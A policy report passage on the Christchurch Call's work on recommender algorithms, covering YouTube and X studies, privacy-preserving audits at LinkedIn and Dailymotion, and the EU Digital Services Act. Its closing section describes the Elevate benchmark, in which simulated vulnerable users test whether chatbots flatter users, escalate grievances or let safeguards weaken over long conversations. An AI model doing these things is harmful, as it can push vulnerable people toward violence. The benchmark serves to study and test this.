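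Other researchers use automated accounts, which can follow recommendations thousands of times under controlled conditions. Haroon and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 accounts on videos of a given political slant and let them follow YouTube's suggestions. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as extremist and conspiratorial ones, never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, but about 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. A company and a campaigner could therefore both truthfully cite the study in their favour. Because the accounts were automated, neither figure measures how many people would have clicked on the recommendations.

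The evidence against ranking is stronger for Twitter, now X. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts the ranking algorithm selected for about 800 users in 2023 with a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%.

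Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested effects on opinion in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative positions on some issues and began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change. This is good evidence that ranking can shift political views, which makes Ardern's claim about radicalisation more credible. But the study found shifts in survey answers toward conservative opinions, which are not extremism, let alone violence. None of these studies specifically measured recommendations of terrorist content.

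### Why the baseline matters

To measure amplification, a researcher divides how much of some content people see with the recommender by how much they would see without it. The second number depends on what "without it" means. As an invented example, suppose extremist clips make up 6 of every 1,000 videos in one man's recommended feed.

| Baseline | Extremist clips per 1,000 videos | Amplification |
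|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the platform's videos | 1 | 6 times |
| The latest videos from channels he follows | 4 | 1.5 times |
| What he picks himself, by searches and links | 8 | 0.75 times |

The same feed amplifies the clips sixfold, amplifies them slightly or reduces them, depending on the baseline. All three results are correct, but the baselines suit different questions. Regulators who want to know whether a feature adds to exposure might prefer the chronological list, while someone asking whether the algorithm or the man is to blame needs to compare the feed with the man's own choices.

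Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the latter kind of comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their automated accounts first copied real users' viewing histories. Some then kept copying the user, while others followed only recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. Milli and her co-authors compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found amplification. The two results do not contradict each other, because the two teams asked different questions about different platforms and content.

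A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because people choose whom to follow partly from what a recommender has already shown them. In the X experiment, users who switched off the algorithm kept following the activists they had discovered through it, which may explain why switching it off changed so little.

User choice and ranking are hard to separate for the same reason. Imran Shakib of the Islamic Council of New Zealand told TVNZ that if someone with extreme views searches for phrases like "destroy Islam", the algorithm will keep amplifying material that supports those views. In his example, the person searches first, the recommender responds, and the person's clicks on some of the results shape the next recommendations. After a month, you couldn't tell from their viewing history how much they would have found without the recommender.

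Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, describe the same problem in audits generally. In an internal audit, Twitter counted how often its ranked feed showed people political posts and found that the feed amplified the political right more than the left. Even with full access to its own data, Twitter could not determine why because of confounding factors, meaning other differences that could produce the same pattern.

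### The sceptics, and the missing data

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-innovation American think tank, opposes broad limits on personalised recommendation. Johnson and Kertai (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, accept that recommendation algorithms "pose legitimate policy challenges" for radicalisation. But they argue that banning or discouraging personalisation would destroy its many benefits, and they prefer tools that let users shape their feeds, along with suitable transparency and independent research. The YouTube studies partly support this position. If most viewers of extremist channels subscribe to them or arrive from elsewhere, switching off recommendations for everyone might do little to reduce extremist viewing, while affecting many people who never see such videos.

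Ardern took a similar position in 2021, when she placed the problem in how companies used algorithms and not in their existence. The disagreement is over how much confidence anyone should have in the present evidence. At the Call's 2022 summit, several speakers complained that third parties lacked the data to audit the algorithms, according to InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call*. Outsiders' failure to find rabbit holes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly for YouTube before 2019, because nobody outside the company can now test the recommender it used then. The lack of data also weakens the case against the platforms, since critics cannot use data they have not seen as proof of harm.

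Platforms have sometimes widened the gap. Imana and colleagues note that Facebook shut down accounts that a New York University project used for transparency research. They also argue that neither privacy nor trade secrets need prevent a proper audit. In their design, an auditor sends the platform a piece of content and a list of people, and the platform uses its algorithm to score the content's relevance to each person. The platform adds random noise to the scores to protect those people's data, then returns them without revealing any code. In the test they worked out, for bias in job advertisements, the noise meant that an auditor typically needed a sample about four times as large, and never more than 6.34 times as large.

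Such an audit could be adapted to test whether a recommender favours extremist clips for people who have never sought them out, which is the easiest part of Ardern's argument to measure. It would not show whether the clips radicalised anyone, because researchers would have to follow people over time to learn that, and very few of those who watch extremist videos turn to violence.

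## What have the algorithm commitments produced?

The commitments on algorithms led to three years of talks and then, in 2023, to a trial in which outside researchers studied recommender records at LinkedIn and Dailymotion without seeing any individual's data. The trial showed that a platform can let outsiders examine its algorithms without handing over private information. But the published accounts do not mention any research question about terrorist or violent extremist content, so the trial left open whether recommenders lead people to such material.

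### The talks about outside access

Much of the early discussion took place at GIFCT, which was helping its member companies keep their promises under the Call. One of its working groups reviewed the research on recommenders in 2021, and another tried to design studies that companies could run in 2022. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) give a participant's account in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*. They belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts, and Knott sat in the 2022 group with officials, academics, citizens' groups and representatives of two big technology companies.

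Knott's team wanted to use experiments that platforms already run. A company testing a new version of its recommender shows it to one randomly chosen group of users, while another group keeps the old version. Outside researchers would work with the company's staff to check whether the two groups differed in how often they watched or searched for extremist content. Because users are assigned to the groups at random, a difference would come from the recommender and not from the users' own tastes. Platforms delete terrorist content when they find it, which leaves little to measure, so the researchers would use stored records of past experiments or count views of borderline material such as hate speech.

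The GIFCT group considered this study alongside two others.

| Proposed study | Question | Main objections | Recommendation, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | What behaviour prompts a recommender to suggest material related to terrorist content? | Companies had no suitable test environment that outsiders could enter | Assemble a research team by October |
| Comparison of recommenders | Does changing the recommender change how users respond to extremist content? | Users might have to consent again, and researchers inside the company might see private data | Meet selected companies to discuss technical and legal problems |
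| Before and after moderation | How does flagging or removing a post affect what the system recommends? | Detailed tables might reveal who users were, and companies would have to store data differently | Redesign the study |

Privacy was a good reason to redesign the moderation study but a weaker one to delay the comparison of recommenders. The group accepted that the published results would pose little danger to anyone, since they would be averages over very large numbers of people. Twitter had already used the same method in its study of political posts.

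The talks were also poorly suited to settling technical questions. Companies mostly sent legal and policy staff to such discussions, and the GIFCT group included no company engineers, so every technical concern had to reach them through someone else. By November 2022, Knott and colleagues knew of no plans for the meetings the group had recommended, and GIFCT had no group dedicated to algorithms for the following year. Knott and colleagues were promoting their own study and had reason to be impatient, but the lack of engineers still mattered, because a policy officer can hardly say whether a company's testing software could measure views of hate speech.

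Leaders created the Call's own workstream on algorithms at the 2021 summit. Its objective was to agree on which methods outsiders could safely use and what information they needed. The objective repeated the 2019 text's protection for trade secrets almost word for word, so the companies' main reservation applied from the start. In July 2022 Ardern and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, promised "research pilots" on algorithms that may lead users to terrorist content, and said new measures would follow at the Call's September summit.

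### The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

The new measure was the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft backed it, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, supplied the technology. Microsoft pledged $500,000 in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022), which described the first project as a "proof of function".

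The plan grew out of work at Twitter. In January 2022 the company's machine-learning ethics team partnered with OpenMined to give outsiders access to unpublished Twitter data. *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* cites Twitter's study of political posts as a perfect example of the research OpenMined hoped to make possible. Twitter also informally offered to run the comparison that Knott's team had proposed, and wanted to connect it to the OpenMined project. Those discussions did not continue, but the Initiative later revived the general idea with more partners.

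Knott and colleagues welcomed the Initiative but warned against waiting for the software. Their study didn't need it, as Twitter's own research had shown, and early results could have informed the laws that several governments were then drafting. They also thought outsiders would still have to talk to engineers, because the people who build a platform's detection systems know best which measures of extremist content are reliable. The warning against waiting now looks justified, since the Initiative built and tested the software, but the comparison that would have addressed the Call's main question about algorithms does not appear to have followed.

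### How the researchers queried data they could not see

Before the trial, a company that wanted to let in an outside auditor had three main options, all with drawbacks. It could hand over a copy of its system, bring the auditor into its offices, or build a special interface that answered only the questions it had anticipated. OpenMined's software, PySyft, offered another way. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, and Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe roughly this procedure:

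1. The platform loads records of what its recommender showed people onto a server that it controls.
2. It gives the researchers mock data, which has the same structure as the real records but reveals nothing private.
3. The researchers write and test their code on the mock data, then send the code to the platform with an explanation of their question.
4. The platform approves or refuses the request.
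5. If it approves, the code runs on the real records and the researchers receive only the result.

The mock data at LinkedIn was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many extreme values. As a result, code that worked in testing ran into problems on the real records, and the researchers had to revise it through repeated requests.

Keeping the records on the company's server does not fully protect the people in them. A researcher could ask how many users saw a certain video, then ask again, leaving out one person. The difference between the two answers would reveal whether that person had seen it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer.

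For a simple count, the standard method sets the size of the noise by dividing the most that one person can change the answer by a privacy parameter, written as the Greek letter epsilon. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy and more noise. If each person appears at most once in the count and epsilon is 0.5, the sum is:

1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

The typical error is therefore about 2. If 1,000 people saw the video, the researcher might receive 998 or 1,003, and about 95% of answers would fall within 6 of the true number. Nobody could tell from such an answer with any confidence whether a particular person saw the video, because adding or removing that person changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most about 1.65.

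The error grows if one person can appear many times in the data. According to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise, each of the roughly 70 million rows in LinkedIn's data recorded the top post in a user's feed in one session. A member with 50 sessions could therefore appear 50 times. Hiding that member's whole history in a simple count at the same epsilon would raise the typical error to about 100.

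Each question also uses up part of a "privacy budget", which LinkedIn's data managers set. If a researcher had a total epsilon of 0.5 and split it evenly between ten simple counts, the typical error in each would rise from 2 to 20. An error of 20 is trivial in a count of a million job posts, but it could make a count of the people who saw a particular terrorist video useless if there were only 30. Researchers who want to use this method to study extremist content will have to ask few questions, group many videos together or persuade the platform to allow a larger budget.

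### What the audits found

In the first phase, which ended on 11 November 2023, four researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent queries to the two platforms. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the Initiative's technical report, published in 2024. *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, a later paper by OpenMined staff and others (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), gives many of the results. It calls the four researchers independent auditors but lists Chen, Bandy, Buckley and Bhatia as members of OpenMined. If these four were the auditors, as seems likely, and already belonged to OpenMined in 2023, they were independent of the platforms but not of the organisation whose software was being tested.

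At LinkedIn, the researchers studied differences between industries and how the choice of algorithm affected job advertisements. Technology, finance and law accounted for a share of posts two to three times their share of American jobs. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". But lawyers and programmers may simply use LinkedIn more than cleaners do. The researchers would have to compare the posts the algorithm put at the top with all the posts it could have chosen, rather than with the national workforce, to find out whether it favoured those industries.

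The Dailymotion data covered 10 million recommendations. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. Detailed results in Wagh and colleagues show that this figure is for the site's main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic. Under another of the site's algorithms, the top 10% received 48%. On LinkedIn, the share was 25% with an AI ranking system and 23% with a traditional one.

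These figures measure how concentrated recommendations are, but they don't establish amplification, since most people may want to watch the same videos. The comparison between the two sites is also less informative than it looks, because one would expect recommendations to be more concentrated on Dailymotion, where a popular video can interest anyone, than on LinkedIn, where posts circulate largely within professional networks.

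The researchers' closest measure of the Call's subject was Dailymotion's "suggestiveness score", which combines signs of violence and sexual content in a video. The main algorithm recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while two others handled only videos that scored below 0.5. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. This is mildly reassuring about violent and sexual material in general, but it is weak evidence about extremism, because a boxing match could score higher than a calm speech in favour of killing Muslims.

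OpenMined's summary of the technical report doesn't mention a query about terrorist or violent extremist content, and neither do Wagh and colleagues. The data might have allowed one, since Dailymotion's records included each video's title and tags, which researchers could have searched for the names of terrorist groups. They would probably have found few examples, for the reason that worried the GIFCT group. Even so, later researchers would have learned from a failed attempt how much data such a study needs.

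The case study on the British government's website goes too far in concluding that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The trial was small and involved two willing companies, and according to the same page, the software was not yet ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help. The trial did weaken the companies' argument for refusing all access, which had held up the talks. The software has also been used for other purposes. Beers and Toner describe a test in which OpenMined helped the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic evaluate a model without revealing the model to the evaluators or the questions to the company. The model and the questions were already public, because the test was a rehearsal for cases in which they would be secret.

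### Missing platforms and a missing second phase

OpenMined installed the software at two platforms, but Twitter, whose data had been the starting point, was not one of them. The most likely explanation is the layoffs after Musk's takeover. The takeover came as Knott's team was finishing its report, and the team added a footnote about the uncertainty. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter in the first phase, so some work may have been done before that lapsed.

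LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which helped to pay for the Initiative. Facebook, YouTube and their owners were not among the partners, and neither company seems to have explained its absence. Meta, Facebook's owner, was open to some outside research on its recommender, since it was then working with academics in Toronto and Berkeley on ways to optimise the Facebook feed for something other than engagement. That project tested whether the feed could increase "online social support", a less sensitive subject for a company than terrorism.

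The absence of Facebook and YouTube matters a great deal for the Call's purpose, because the attacker broadcast on Facebook and named YouTube as a major source of inspiration. LinkedIn works well for testing privacy software, but people mostly post about work there, so it is a poor place to look for violent extremists.

A second phase does not appear to have taken place. OpenMined presented the project at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and says the organisers chose it as one of 50 from 770 submissions. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) described a global research network as something participants "would like" to build in future phases. Neither LinkedIn nor Dailymotion is known to have changed a recommender because of the first phase.

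### Voluntary access and European law

Every platform in the trial could refuse any question, so Beers and Toner recommend laws that would require companies to cooperate with important research. Knott's colleagues also turned towards regulation. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supported their project, reports in *Governance and Human Rights* that their attempts at voluntary pilots had met "some challenges" and that they would now help European bodies apply the Digital Services Act.

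That law, which the European Union adopted in 2022, requires much of what the Call left up to companies. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and assess the "systemic risks" of their recommenders. These include the spread of illegal content and threats to public security, according to *Fixing Recommender Systems*, by Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech. The largest platforms must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers data for studying these risks. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but a regulator rules on the objection. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Enforcement has been less impressive than the text. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), YouTube's auditors reported checking that users' choices changed their recommendations,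 but TikTok's auditors "could not obtain sufficient evidence" to assess all the changes to its recommender over the full period. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms and auditors had each devised their own definitions and methods, which makes the results hard to compare. The law still has a clear advantage over the Call, because Facebook and YouTube cannot opt out of it.

### The foundation's work on chatbots

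Ardern became the Call's unpaid special envoy in April 2023, after leaving office. Ash's remark that attention and money had moved to artificial intelligence also applies to his own organisation. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which has coordinated the work since 2024, still lists platform design and algorithms among its programmes, but its most prominent recent project concerns AI chatbots.

The project is a benchmark called Elevate, which the foundation developed with Digital Public Square, a non-profit. It tests how chatbots respond to people who may be coming to support violence. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 had drawn attention to such risks because the attacker had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Previous tests mostly covered practical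 help with tasks such as planning an attack or producing propaganda, while Elevate covers an earlier stage, when someone is forming a motive.

Its designers used public evidence about extremists to write opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, and asked experts to check that the messages were realistic. The experts included people who work directly with those leaving violent movements. A simulated user then exchanged several messages with each chatbot, because safeguards can weaken and flattery can increase as a conversation goes on.

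In the first kind of scenario, the user looks for information about extremist ideas, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or leave out part of an answer. In the second, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more extreme. For example, if a user blames immigrants for the loss of a job, the chatbot could acknowledge the distress without agreeing about the cause, or it could supply new reasons for hatred.

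In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, the foundation's principal strategic adviser, said it had tested 11 chatbots. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges give it a failing mark. Rice said the foundation did not require unanimity because people, including some of the experts it consulted, disagree about what counts as harm at such an early stage. The rule is sensible for a contested subject, but it hides close calls. With five judges, a conversation that two considered dangerous would get the same pass as one that worried nobody. A score showing how the judges split would be more useful to a company deciding which replies to fix.

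Anyone can talk to a public chatbot, so Elevate's testers depend much less on a company's permission than researchers in the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, who need the company's private records. But the benchmark uses simulated users, so it measures whether a chatbot's replies are the kind that experts consider dangerous, not whether they change what real people believe or do.

Jankowicz writes that almost nobody else is measuring this risk, though there is at least one other substantial effort. For *Radicalisation in closed loops*, published in July 2026, the extremism research group ISD tested chatbots across several ideologies and phases of radicalisation, and examined whether their replies escalated or calmed the exchange. If a chatbot did badly in both sets of tests, it would be harder for its maker to blame the wording of the prompts or the strictness of one panel of judges.
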